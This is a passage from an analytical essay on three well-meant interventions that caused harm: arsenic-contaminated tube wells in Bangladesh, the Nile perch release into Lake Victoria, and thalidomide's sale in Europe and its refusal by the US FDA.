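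The national survey gives a better idea of how many people drank the contaminated water. In its first phase in 1998, 35% of 2,022 samples exceeded 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre and 8.4% exceeded 300. The complete results appeared in Kinniburgh and Smedley's *Arsenic contamination of groundwater in Bangladesh* (2001). According to *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma*, the surveyors concluded that 35 million people were drinking water above the national limit and 57 million above the WHO's.

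After 1999, testers checked about five million wells and painted 1.4 million pumps red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe. Many families responded quickly, and around a fifth of the population changed its water source. But *Access to Drinking-water and Arsenicosis in Bangladesh* (Caldwell, Smith and colleagues, 2006) found that only 13% of women knew in 2002 that arsenic could kill. In 2009, about 20 million people were still drinking water above the national limit.

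### What the arsenic did

Much of the evidence on deaths comes from the Health Effects of Arsenic Longitudinal Study, or HEALS, in Araihazar, a district east of the capital, Dhaka. The researchers first sampled 5,966 neighbouring wells in an area of 25 square kilometres. Between 2000 and 2002 they recruited 11,746 adults who had mainly used one of those wells for at least three years, as *Association between Arsenic Exposure from Drinking Water and Longitudinal Change* describes. They followed the participants' health for two decades and repeatedly measured the arsenic in their urine, which shows recent intake. An ethics committee in Bangladesh had insisted that the team help reduce people's exposure, not just observe it.

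The first results on deaths came out in 2010. People whose wells had the most arsenic, 150 to 864 micrograms per litre, died at a rate nearly 70% higher than those with the least. The researchers attributed about a fifth of all deaths in the study to arsenic. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health headlined its own announcement *One in Five Deaths in Bangladesh Linked to Arsenic*, extending the figure to the whole country, although the study covered only Araihazar, one badly affected district.

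The 2010 study also found that people who started with high arsenic levels and then lowered them were no less likely to die. ENN's *The Dangers of Arsenic* concluded that clean water came too late to help them.

After a longer follow-up, the researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Their analysis, published in November 2025, covered 10,977 participants and deaths up to 2022. Average arsenic in urine had fallen from 283 to 132 micrograms per gram of creatinine, a substance researchers measure to correct for a sample's dilution. Each 200-microgram fall in a person's level was linked to a 22% lower risk of dying from chronic disease, according to NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025). People who went from high to low levels were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose levels stayed high, and about as likely as those whose levels had always been low.

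The two results are compatible if the risk falls slowly. In Columbia Climate School's *Reducing Arsenic in Drinking Water Cuts Risk of Death* (2025), Lex van Geen, one of the researchers, compares this decline to the one that follows quitting smoking. The harm to adults was therefore more reversible than doctors had feared, but Columbia Magazine reports that researchers think the damage to young children's brains is permanent.

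However, the study did not randomly assign people to switch wells, and those who switched may have looked after their health in other ways. The researchers adjusted for smoking, education and body weight, and found that larger falls in arsenic went with larger falls in risk, while rising exposure went with more deaths. Switching seems very likely to have reduced the risk, though perhaps by less than half.

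Buchmann and colleagues object more specifically that some of the extra deaths in the 2010 figures may have been due to poverty, because the clean wells in Araihazar were concentrated in richer villages, where families had 42% more assets. A separate Bangladeshi study of about 116,000 people did adjust for household assets. *Update of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food* lists its results, which show 26% more non-accidental deaths among people whose water contained 50 to 149 micrograms of arsenic per litre than among those below 10, and 35% more among those above 300. Adjusting for a family's assets may not remove every effect of living in a poor village, but an increase of about a third is probably a safer estimate than 70%.

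### The British survey and the House of Lords

In 1992 two scientists from the British Geological Survey, Davies and Exley, tested groundwater in central and north-eastern Bangladesh for Britain's overseas aid ministry. They looked for 31 trace elements, but not arsenic. Binod Sutradhar, a local carpenter who had painful lumps on his hands and feet, sued the Survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council, for negligence. His claim was the test case for hundreds of villagers.

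His lawyers argued that competent scientists should have known by 1992 that the water might contain arsenic. The WHO listed arsenic as a drinking-water hazard, and the title of the scientists' report included the words "possible toxicity of groundwater to fish and humans". The lawyers also claimed that the report had led the health authorities to think the water was safe. The council replied that the study was part of an irrigation project, that nobody had asked the Survey whether the water was fit to drink, and that no reasonable researcher would have tested for arsenic there without a special reason.

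In 2003 the High Court allowed the case to go to trial, but the Court of Appeal struck it out the next year by two votes to one. Lord Justice Clarke, who dissented, gave weight to evidence that the Bangladeshi government relied heavily on foreign organisations for its data. He thought the scientists should have considered the people who drank the water when they chose what to test for and how to report the results.

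In July 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, called the claim hopeless. The judges held that the Survey owed Sutradhar no duty of care, the legal obligation to avoid carelessly injuring someone. The Survey had no connection with the drinking-water programme, and its report listed exactly what the scientists had tested for, according to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. Even if the Survey had owed a duty, one opinion in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* said, Sutradhar would have had to show that it was negligent not to question "the current orthodoxy that it was unnecessary to test for arsenic".

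The ruling settled who was legally responsible, but no court heard the full evidence on whether the scientists had been careless. Their failure to test for arsenic looks like a sincere error that other experts shared. A long list of tested elements can reassure a reader who doesn't notice what is missing. But a test in 1992 would have revealed the arsenic only about a year before it was discovered anyway, a much shorter delay than the six years between the discovery and the national campaign.

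### Did the wells do more good than harm?

Defenders of the programme point out that it was meant to save children, and that far fewer children now die. Between 1960 and 1996, deaths before the age of five fell from 247 to 112 per thousand births. Atkins and colleagues attribute at least part of the decline to the wells.

It is uncertain how much the wells contributed to the fall in infant deaths. In the 1970s, 140 of every thousand infants died, up to 36 of them from diarrhoea. Those figures later fell to 65 and 13, so the drop in diarrhoea deaths accounts for less than a third of the improvement. Oral rehydration, a cheap drink of sugar and salts that keeps sick children from dying of dehydration, spread during the same period and caused some of that drop.

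Buchmann and colleagues tested this more directly by studying families who left their wells after 1999. Using data on 12,277 children in Barisal, a heavily contaminated district, they compared households in the same village whose nearest wells had high or low arsenic. Arsenic varies almost at random over short distances, so the two groups were otherwise very similar. Their children died at nearly the same rate until officials urged families to abandon the contaminated wells. After 2000, deaths before the age of five were 46% higher in the high-arsenic group, or about five extra deaths per hundred children.

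The likely reason is that families now used ponds, or carried water home from further away and stored it where dirty hands and cups could contaminate it. The economists found no measurable increase in deaths where several deep wells stood within 400 metres. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011) also linked the campaign to more diarrhoea.

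For babies, however, Ideas for India's *water quality awareness and behaviour change* reports that mothers in contaminated areas breastfed for longer after the campaign and that infant health improved. This may conflict less with the Barisal study than it seems to. Babies who drink only breast milk avoid both arsenic and germs, and the Barisal estimate of the increase in deaths is too imprecise to distinguish from zero for the first year alone, though the increase is clearer when older children are included.

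Buchmann and her co-authors go further and argue that arsenic did not measurably shorten adult lives in Barisal, so young children, at least, might be better off drinking from contaminated wells where no other germ-free water is available. The claim about adults is weak. They found no extra adult deaths in contaminated households before 2000, but most of the wells were then less than twenty years old, which is too short a time for arsenic to have caused many cancers. After 2000, the death rate among adults in those households was 27% higher than among their neighbours. The economists attribute the higher rate to the new water sources, but deaths from earlier arsenic exposure would have begun to appear at about the same time.

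A rough calculation suggests that whether a family should leave a contaminated well depends on how much arsenic is in it. By an estimate that Smith and colleagues cite, drinking a litre a day at 50 micrograms per litre could give a person a lifetime risk of fatal cancer as high as 1.3 in 100, and at 500 micrograms about 13 in 100. Leaving the well led to about five more child deaths per 100 children. Wells at 60 and 500 micrograms were both painted red, but on these figures a family with no other clean water would face more risk by leaving the first and less by leaving the second. The risks of staying and leaving are equal at around 200 micrograms, or lower if one counts heart disease and allows for villagers drinking more than a litre a day in the heat.

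The campaign against arsenic was another well-meant policy that experts applied to a whole country before anyone had measured its side effects. In 2004 the government decided to favor surface water over groundwater, partly from an unfounded fear that the deep wells also contained arsenic.

The original programme very probably saved many children, though nobody knows how many. It also caused a great many adult deaths that could have been avoided without giving up the wells. About seven in ten of the wells tested after 1999 were safe, and most of the unsafe ones were close to a safe one. If engineers had tested for arsenic from the start, most families could have avoided it and still been protected from germs by using a neighbour's pump or drilling deeper.

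## The Nile perch in Lake Victoria

The Nile perch is a predatory fish that can grow to two metres and 200 kilograms. In the 1950s and early 1960s, fisheries officers in East Africa released a few hundred into Lake Victoria, which had none, to make its fishery more valuable. The perch stayed scarce for about twenty years and then multiplied until they dominated the lake, while some 200 species of small native fish disappeared. The perch also supplied a new export industry that earns the region more than $200 million a year. Unlike the contaminated wells in Bangladesh, which villagers could stop using, the perch could not be removed from the lake.

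### What the fisheries officers wanted

By the early 1950s, fishermen were overfishing the lake's two native tilapia species, its main food fish. Most of the other fish were haplochromines, small, bony cichlids that sold badly and that colonial officials called "trash fish". As early as 1927, someone had suggested adding a large predator that would eat the trash fish and could itself be sold. In the debate that followed, according to the Ugandan fisheries scientist Ogutu-Ohwayo, supporters of introducing Nile perch hoped it would draw fishermen away from the crowded inshore waters. They expected no harm to the tilapia, because perch and tilapia already lived together in Lakes Albert and Turkana. The Uganda Game and Fisheries Department also wanted a good sport fish.

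Scientists at the East African Fisheries Research Organization in Jinja, Uganda, opposed the plan, and the biologist Geoffrey Fryer published their case in 1960. He feared the perch would eat tilapia as well as haplochromines, and argued that nobody could predict what a large predator would do to fish that had evolved without one. By that reasoning, Lake Albert was a poor guide because its tilapia had evolved alongside perch. Opponents also noted that a predator must eat many kilograms of prey to gain one kilogram, so a lake can yield much less predator than prey.

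A. M. Anderson of the Game and Fisheries Department replied in *Further Observations Concerning the Proposed Introduction of Nile Perch into Lake Victoria* (1961), summarising Fryer's charge as "ignorance of several fundamental biological concepts".

The dispute was mainly about the tilapia fishery. Biologists did not establish until the mid-1970s that the trash fish were a species flock, hundreds of species that had evolved very quickly from a common ancestor. The officers who had proposed feeding these fish to the perch therefore did not know how remarkable they were.

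### The secret release

The perch were already in Lake Victoria by the time Fryer and Anderson were arguing in print. Fishermen brought eight of them to the Jinja scientists in 1960. *The Nile Perch in Lake Victoria* (Pringle, 2005) quotes a 1978 letter to a newspaper from John Ofulla Amaras, a former fish guard. Amaras wrote that he and his colleagues had put perch from Lake Albert into Lake Victoria in August 1954, on Anderson's orders. A second guard confirmed the release to Pringle but dated it to 1955.

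In 1955, officers legally stocked Nile perch downstream of the Owen Falls Dam. The department always maintained that the fish had then entered the lake by accident through the dam's turbines, which would have required them to swim upstream. Pringle's *The Origins of the Nile Perch in Lake Victoria* (2005) concludes that members of the department probably made repeated secret releases in the mid-1950s.

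If Amaras was right, Anderson was defending a "proposed" introduction that he had ordered seven years earlier. He may have sincerely believed in the perch, but the secrecy was dishonest, and it defeated the only check in place. Three territories shared Lake Victoria, and their agreement was hard to get, so officers stocked the smaller Lake Kyoga partly as a trial, but by Amaras's account the perch went into both lakes in the same month.

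The trial would have been informative. Perch and other introduced fish appeared in the commercial catches of Lake Kyoga, which is about a thirtieth of the size of Lake Victoria, by 1958, and perch made up about half of the landings by 1968. According to Ogutu-Ohwayo, native tilapia had by then fallen to less than 5% of the catch, and landings of a native catfish had dropped from 233 tons in 1961 to 4.8 tons in 1965. Officials might still have approved the larger release, since the new fish sold well, but they would have known that native fish would probably decline.

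The discovery that perch were breeding in Lake Victoria weakened the opposition to stocking them, and officers began to do it openly. *Was Lates Late?* lists 35 young adults and 339 fingerlings released at Entebbe in 1962 and 1963. Nobody seems to have punished the scientists who objected. Pringle thinks they failed partly because they did not know how to deal with the political process. No one had the legal authority to decide for the whole lake, but in practice anyone who could carry live fish to the shore could make that decision.

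### Twenty quiet years, then a collapse

For about two decades the plan seemed to have failed, though in the mid-1970s several ecologists judged it a modest success because native catches looked stable and the perch attracted some anglers. Then perch numbers rose roughly a hundredfold in ten years. The boom started in Uganda and Kenya in the later 1970s and in Tanzania's Mwanza Gulf in the early 1980s.

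| Measure | Before the boom | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Haplochromines' share of the lake's fish, by weight | About 80% | Less than 1% |
| Haplochromines in an hour's trawl, Mwanza Gulf | 1,140 kg | Almost none |
| Nile perch landed | 335 tons (1975) | 381,000 tons (1990) |
| All fish landed | 100,000 tons a year (early 1970s) | 500,000 tons (1989) |

The trawl figure comes from *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania*, which formally describes a fish that had been common in the gulf until 1985. The figures for total landings are Pringle's. Other estimates start from 30,000 tons in the late 1970s, which would make the rise much steeper.

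Steady growth could explain much of the delay, which has long puzzled biologists. If 400 fish doubled in number every eighteen months (an invented rate), there would be about 40,000 after ten years, fewer than one per square kilometre of lake, and fishermen would hardly ever see one. There would be 4 million after twenty years and 400 million after thirty. Fishing may also have helped the perch. Some haplochromines eat young perch, so once fishing had reduced the number of haplochromines, more perch would have survived to eat the rest. Either way, twenty years without visible harm was weak evidence that the release was safe.

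The figure of 200 lost species comes from Frans Witte and his colleagues, who published it in 1992. It must be an extrapolation, because the Mwanza Gulf was the only place where anyone had monitored individual fish species since before the boom. In 2005, Witte's team still wrote only that some 200 species "might have disappeared", in a passage reproduced on Vision in Cichlids, a website about the lake's fish.

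Later surveys changed the estimate of how many species the lake had more than the estimate of how many it lost. When the collapse began, writers usually put the total at about 300. Vision in Cichlids' *Monophyletic species stock* reports that surveys between 1989 and 1992 found about 30 new species, and that sampling along rocky shores soon afterwards added another 100. The usual estimate is now more than 500, so 200 extinctions would be about 40% of the flock rather than two-thirds.

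Some fish that biologists had feared extinct have also reappeared. By 2005 plankton-eating haplochromines were more abundant in the Mwanza Gulf than before the boom, though only 8 of the original 12 species remained. Surveys found only one of 30 species that ate insects or other fish.

### Why nobody could recall the perch

A few officials released a few hundred Nile perch into Lake Victoria, and the fish then multiplied and spread without a budget or any further decisions. A programme that depends on a budget, by contrast, usually ends when the money runs out. The Great Leap's grain quotas did harm only as long as officials collected them each autumn. Bangladesh's tube wells kept spreading after UNICEF reduced its support, but somebody had to buy each one.

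With this kind of irreversibility, the size of the original act is almost no guide to the size of the result. The act is easiest to undo early, when its effects are hardest to see. In 1960 the perch were few and had not yet spread far, and a determined effort to net them out might have had some chance, but the officers added more perch instead.

By 1985 it was too late to remove the Nile perch from Lake Victoria. A workshop at a European congress of fish biologists called for intensive fishing of the perch, a search for biological means of controlling them, and keeping threatened species in aquaria and gene banks until the lake was safe for them. *The Nile Perch Question*, a 1980s review by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, judged that eradicating the perch would be "virtually impossible". David Collingridge, a theorist of technology, advised planners to prefer decisions they could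 later correct, but the decision to introduce the perch had become impossible to correct before anyone saw the harm.

Heavy fishing has reduced the perch's numbers and average size since about 1990, which helped the surviving haplochromines recover. But the species that died out cannot be brought back, and by the time biologists were calling for action, many thousands of people made their living from perch and did not want them removed.

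### Predation or pollution

The perch may not be the only cause of the haplochromines' decline. As the population around the lake grew, farming, tree-felling and sewage washed nitrogen and phosphorus into the water. These nutrients feed algae, which make the water murky and, when they die and rot, use up the oxygen in deeper water, leaving haplochromines less room to live. Murky water can also destroy species without killing any fish, because females recognise males of their own species by colour. When they can't see the colours, related species interbreed and merge.

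Scientists had no regular fish surveys from before the late 1970s, so they tested this explanation using mud from the lake floor, which builds up in datable layers. King, Wienhues and colleagues (2024), in *Anthropogenic Eutrophication Drives Major Food Web Changes in Mwanza Gulf, Lake Victoria*, measured phosphorus and algal pigments in the mud. Both began to rise around 1920, more than thirty years before anyone released a perch. The population of water fleas, tiny animals that many fish eat, collapsed around 1957, when there were still hardly any perch. The perch therefore can't have started the growth of algae by eating the fish that kept the algae in check.

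A related team, Ngoepe, Merz and colleagues, studied 635 fossil fish teeth from two cores that reach back about 200 years (*Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria*, 2024). In the core nearer the shore, tilapia and their close relatives began to decline around 1939, while haplochromine teeth became more common until about 1954 and then declined. In the deeper core, haplochromines had been declining since the early nineteenth century. The researchers conclude that pollution started the decline of the smaller cichlids, that fishing may have started the decline of the larger ones, and that the perch may then have sped up the collapse.

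This is the best evidence so far on the order of events, and it makes it hard to argue that the lake was healthy until the perch arrived. It supports the pollution theory less well than the researchers suggest. A decline that began in the early 1800s can't be due to pollution that began around 1920. The evidence for that decline also rests on few fossils, since the deeper core held only about a fifth as many teeth as the other. Both cores come from a single gulf, which receives a lot of sewage. Haplochromine teeth can't be sorted by species, so the cores show how abundant the fish were but not when any species died out.

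The trawl records are much harder to explain without the perch. Despite any changes since 1954, a boat in the Mwanza Gulf could still catch more than a ton of haplochromines an hour shortly before the perch boom. Within ten years, they had almost vanished from the open waters. Haplochromines also crashed in nearby Lake Nabugabo, a small lake where officials had released perch but pollution was much milder.

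Ogutu-Ohwayo considered whether fishing could have caused the decline of native fish in Lake Kyoga. From 1958 some fishermen there switched to nets with a wider mesh to catch the larger introduced fish. This should have let more of the small native fish escape, but they kept declining.

Haplochromines came back in the 1990s as fishermen caught more perch, but King and colleagues note that the water near the shore was clearing at the same time, so the cause of the recovery is ambiguous. Most likely, pollution and fishing had weakened the native fish for decades, and the perch caused most of the sudden collapse. These causes also reinforced each other, because the fishing boom drew people to the lake, and they cut down trees to smoke the oily perch, which wouldn't dry in the sun.

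### Who gained and who lost

The introduction largely worked by the standard the officers set themselves. Aloo, Njiru and colleagues (2017) accept in *Impacts of Nile Perch, Lates niloticus, introduction on the ecology* that it achieved its aim of raising fish production, though with severe side effects. Unlike the native fish, perch were large enough to fillet and export. In 1996 Uganda earned $46 million from fish, its second most valuable export after coffee. Fish processing created 180,000 jobs around the lake in the 1980s, and Pringle cites an estimate that the three countries gained a net $280 million between 1975 and 1989.

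Fryer's argument about yields therefore looks wrong so far. Few people had wanted the haplochromines, so the perch turned a little-used stock into a valuable one, much as the officers had hoped. But the lake was producing about twice as much plant matter as before and had far more boats on it, so the perch can't account for the whole increase in yields. Fryer did not change his mind, and in 1986 he still called the perch "criminally introduced".

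In 2003 Pringle interviewed fifteen fishermen at six landing beaches in Kenya and Uganda. Many had distrusted the perch at first, and some had heard that it caused leprosy or ate children. They changed their minds once it began to fetch money, and one man credited it with replacing his village's thatched huts with permanent houses. Most were also worried about the native fish they no longer caught, but a Kenyan beach chairman, comparing those fish with the perch, said the old species "cannot give us money".

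The gains went mainly to people who already had some money. Catching large perch takes a sturdy boat, strong nets and preferably a motor, and boat owners earned two to four times as much as their hired crews. Kasakya Hassan, a Ugandan who could not afford the nets, still fished for haplochromines and feared they would run out. Women traditionally processed and traded the catch, but factories took over much of the processing, and men took over most of the perch trade. Crews followed the fish from beach to beach, often taking new wives, which helped to spread HIV. In Kenya the price of perch rose more than sixfold between 1991 and 2002, and some lakeside families could no longer afford it. Critics blamed exports for hunger among these families, though child malnutrition around the lake was no worse than the national averages.

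The introduction looks like a success only if the lost species count for little, as they did to the officers in the 1950s. Some of those species might have died out anyway, from pollution or from the trawlers that planners later wanted to use to catch them. The officers were also lucky that perch numbers boomed while demand for white fish was growing in Europe. In the early 1970s, the research institute at Jinja could get rid of its perch only by selling them very cheaply.

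## Thalidomide: sold in Europe, refused in the United States

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to patients as a harmless sleeping pill and a remedy for morning sickness, until two physicians found in 1961 that it damaged children in the womb. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number born with malformations at 10,000 or more worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. For fourteen months, until the news from Germany arrived, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up the application to sell the drug in the United States. Investigators later found 17 affected births there.

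Unlike the people who introduced the Nile perch, Grünenthal could withdraw thalidomide, so the toll depended mostly on how long people took to notice the harm.

### A sedative that could not kill

Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the 1950s, were lethal in overdose, so a sedative that could not kill would have been an advance. Grünenthal's scientists thought they had found one. In a mouse study published in 1956, they reported that even 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight did not kill half the animals, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of Luminal, a common barbiturate, did.

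*About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) describes how the same study tested for sleep. The researchers hung a cage of eight mice on a spring. Whenever the mice moved, a wire dipped into acid and produced hydrogen, so less hydrogen meant less movement. They counted half the normal activity as "sleep", so no mouse had to fall asleep.

The low toxicity was also misleading because animals absorb thalidomide poorly, so a huge dose by mouth may put little of the drug into the blood. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz later said the 1956 papers on the drug had so little scientific value that no journal should have accepted them. Trials on patients began in 1955 but were too short to reveal side effects that develop over months.

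Grünenthal sent recommendations for thalidomide to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* notes that advertisements called the drug completely safe until the end. Doctors handed out free samples for morning sickness. West Germans could buy the drug, under the name Contergan, without a prescription. The country had no effective drug law under which a regulator might have tested the company's claims. About five million people took the drug between 1957 and 1961.

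Nobody had given thalidomide to pregnant animals before giving it to patients. Many doctors still assumed that the placenta protected the fetus from drugs. Sources disagree about whether a test would have exposed the danger. *The History of Thalidomide* points out that researchers produced fetal damage in laboratory animals soon after the drug's withdrawal. Ruthenberg replies that nobody demanded such tests in the 1950s or would have known which species to use. Rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than the New Zealand White rabbit, so a company that tested only rodents might have missed the danger.

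### Four years to find the cause

The first victim was probably the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had taken samples home to his pregnant wife. The girl was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956. More affected children were born from the middle of 1958, but more than three years passed before anyone connected their birth defects with thalidomide.

This delay had little to do with biology. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* reports that cases appeared seven to eight months after thalidomide reached a country's pharmacies. Canada began selling it in April 1961 and saw its first cases in December. Arsenic poisoning, by contrast, takes far longer to show. Evidence on thalidomide existed within a year of the launch, but it was scattered among hospitals that each saw a few cases.

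The typical injury was phocomelia, in which hands or feet grow almost directly from the shoulders or hips. It occurs naturally in fewer than one in 100,000 births, so most obstetricians never see a case, and a doctor who saw one had no reason to suspect an epidemic. West Germany kept no register that would have shown the increase, and officials were reluctant to monitor such births because the Nazis had used medical records to sterilise and murder disabled people. Some doctors blamed radioactive fallout. Thalidomide was hard to suspect because a dose that maimed the child only made the mother sleepy, and many mothers forgot they had taken a few sleeping pills or didn't think them worth mentioning.

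Karl Schulte-Hillen, a parent and law student in Hamburg, started the investigation that succeeded. His son was born with shortened arms in April 1961, six weeks after his sister had a baby with similar injuries. He took the case to Lenz, who at first thought the cause was genetic. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how the two men drove from house to house in an old Volkswagen, asking families what the mothers had eaten, used and taken. They learned that one hospital in Münster had delivered twenty babies without arms.

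Another physician, Wiedemann, published 27 cases that September and suspected a poison, but he believed Americans were taking thalidomide widely without harm. The drug's record in Europe similarly reassured Merrell, the company that wanted to sell it in the United States.

A third German investigator, H. Weicker, came even closer. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the American government, writes in a memoir published by the FDA that Weicker asked American medical centres whether they had seen more of these deformities, and only Cincinnati had. Merrell was based there, and so was one of the doctors testing its tablets. But Weicker ruled the drug out because he believed that pharmacies all over America sold it, so any deformities it caused should have appeared nationwide. Kelsey adds that letters from Grünenthal would have given a reader the false impression that American pharmacies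 sold thalidomide.

Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that on November 11, 1961, the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned to Lenz that she had taken Contergan. Four days later he telephoned Grünenthal. A newspaper published his suspicions on November 26, and the company withdrew the drug the next day. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride had already delivered three malformed babies within a few weeks, all of whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He had warned Distillers, the British distributor, without result. That December, he reported in a letter to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy had severe abnormalities.

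German doctors reported 1,515 cases among children born in 1961 and 927 in 1962, but Ruthenberg counts only 14 from 1963 to 1967. Withdrawal therefore ended the harm about as fast as the length of pregnancy allowed, so if someone had linked the drug to the injuries one year earlier, nearly all the children affected in 1962 and perhaps half of those affected in 1961 would have escaped injury. News reports of the final warning named only Contergan, so Swedish doctors and patients did not realise that two local brands, Neurosedyn and Noxodyn, contained the same drug.

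### What Grünenthal knew

Grünenthal received reports of side effects before the launch, and by 1959 it had a report of possible nerve damage. Patients who took the drug for months developed numbness, tingling and cramps in their feet and hands, and some never recovered.

On April 14, 1960, Heinrich Mückter, Grünenthal's head of research, complained in an internal document that reports of side effects were increasing and that doctors and pharmacists wanted to restrict Contergan to prescription. He wrote that "everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement", because much of the company's income came from over-the-counter sales. Contergan brought in nearly half of Grünenthal's revenue that year. In 1960 the company added a warning to the label that described the symptoms as allergic reactions that would go away when the patient stopped taking the drug. It did not apply for prescription-only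 status until May 1961.

From early 1960 at the latest, nobody who had read the complaints could honestly call the drug completely safe. But these complaints concerned adults. No comparable document shows that the company knew about the birth defects before Lenz's call. Ruthenberg calls the company's conduct a scandal but regards the birth defects as an accident nobody could have predicted. The employee who gave the tablets to his pregnant wife plainly trusted them. An American doctor who toured Germany in 1962 was struck by how many victims were children of drug-company employees.

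When Lenz telephoned, Mückter would not admit that he knew of reports of adverse effects. Ruthenberg says Mückter was lying. A criminal trial of Grünenthal officials ended in December 1970 without a guilty verdict, after the company had agreed to pay victims 100 million marks. In 2012 its chief executive apologised to them but, the journalist Valle Thiele reports, insisted that Grünenthal had developed the drug according to the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence excuses the company's failure to test the drug on pregnant animals, but not its handling of the nerve damage.

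Honesty about the nerve damage might also have protected children, because fewer pregnant women would have taken the drug. The evidence from Sweden is mixed. Sweden required a prescription from the start, and more than 100 children were still affected in a population of about 7.5 million. West Germany's toll per head was several times higher. The prescription rule probably reduced the harm, though weaker advertising could also explain the difference.

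Most doctors who prescribed thalidomide were almost certainly sincere. They could not see the company's files, and the literature they received described the drug as safe. They could have refused to prescribe it but, like the Bangladeshi families who bought wells, saw no reason to.

### How the refusal worked

Since 1938, American law had required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress passed the law after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’*. The medicine's makers had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent.

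This form of prior approval had a serious flaw, because the company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Staff reminded reviewers of the deadline on the 59th day, but Kelsey understood that the agency had once missed it.

Merrell applied to the FDA on September 12, 1960, to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the file because they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill. She was a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency in August, and this was the second application she was assigned. The chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama reviewed it with her.

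Geismar, who had trained in Germany, noticed mistakes in the translations of the German research. Oyama pointed out that the drug might have seemed safe in animals only because they absorbed it poorly. Kelsey found that many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were more like testimonials than studies. She also showed part of the application to her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that he called it "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon" and noted that no other substance could be said to have no lethal dose.

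On November 10, just before the deadline, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete. This kept the drug off the market without rejecting the application, and each new submission from Merrell started another 60 days. Scientific American describes this as a loophole that Barbara Moulton, a former FDA officer, revealed to Kelsey. Kelsey's memoir describes it as ordinary procedure that the agency's chemists taught to new medical officers. Either way, she had to list specific faults in the application but did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous.

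Merrell wanted Kevadon on the market before Christmas, the best season for sedative sales. Joseph Murray, the company's representative to the FDA, repeatedly telephoned and visited Kelsey, and in January 1961 he complained to her superiors.

In late January or early February, Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who described nerve symptoms in four patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. The issue was dated December 31 but had arrived late because of a postal strike. She waited to see whether Murray would mention the letter. He didn't, and on February 23 she asked him about it. He admitted he had seen it. A week earlier, he had written urgently to Distillers about it. Distillers had heard from Florence about two years before and was already printing a warning on its British labels when Merrell applied.

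The FDA asked Merrell to find out whether any American patients had nerve damage. Murray travelled to Europe and came back suggesting the cause might be a poor diet. On May 25 Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage without disclosing it "forthrightly". Murray thought this was slightly libellous.

Because a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, she asked what nine months might do to a fetus. During the war she had helped to show that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, a malaria drug that adult rabbits broke down easily. Her colleagues were worried about several recent cases of drugs harming fetuses, including hormones given to prevent miscarriage that had partly masculinised baby girls. Merrell could offer only a study of women in late pregnancy, and it refused to do another.

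Merrell offered to print a warning that nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Kelsey's superiors might reasonably have accepted that, since the FDA had approved other drugs with similar warnings. The warning would have come too late for many women, because thalidomide does its damage in the first weeks of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. But the FDA did not approve the drug, because Merrell had still not satisfied it about the nerve damage. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a memo of September 26, 1961, in which Kelsey told Murray, who was trying to get the brochures printed in October, that the nerve damage and the drug's safety in pregnancy both still concerned her.

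On November 30 Murray rang to say that Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug. Merrell formally withdrew its application on March 8, 1962.

### The tablets that got through

The 1938 law let companies distribute an unapproved drug for testing and set few rules for supervising the tests. Merrell had named thirty or forty investigators in its correspondence with the FDA, but it had sent tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* puts the total at 2.5 million tablets. Merrell's salesmen told doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients never learned that the drug was experimental.

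Ray Nulsen, an obstetrician in Cincinnati, was one of Merrell's investigators. A 1961 article published under his name, but written by Merrell's medical director, reported good results with thalidomide in the last three months of pregnancy, when the drug no longer causes limb defects. Ruthenberg reports that Nulsen must also have given the tablets to women earlier in pregnancy, because there are records of more than a dozen typical malformations and stillbirths among babies he delivered. If he had kept proper records, he might have discovered the danger before Lenz did.

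The recall of the tablets took until July 20, 1962, almost eight months after Murray's call. In December 1961 Merrell warned only the investigators it had named to the FDA, and the agency assumed these were all the doctors who had the drug. Most of the others heard nothing until February or March. In April 1962 the cardiologist Helen Taussig, just back from six weeks in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs of the children. The FDA demanded a complete list of doctors only after that.

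The FDA traced ten affected births to Merrell's trial tablets and seven to tablets that mothers got abroad. The true number was probably higher. Kelsey did not claim to have found every case, since doctors kept poor records, some parents wanted privacy, and nobody could count the miscarriages. Ten births from the trial also seems low considering Nulsen's patients alone.

### Kelsey, the law and luck

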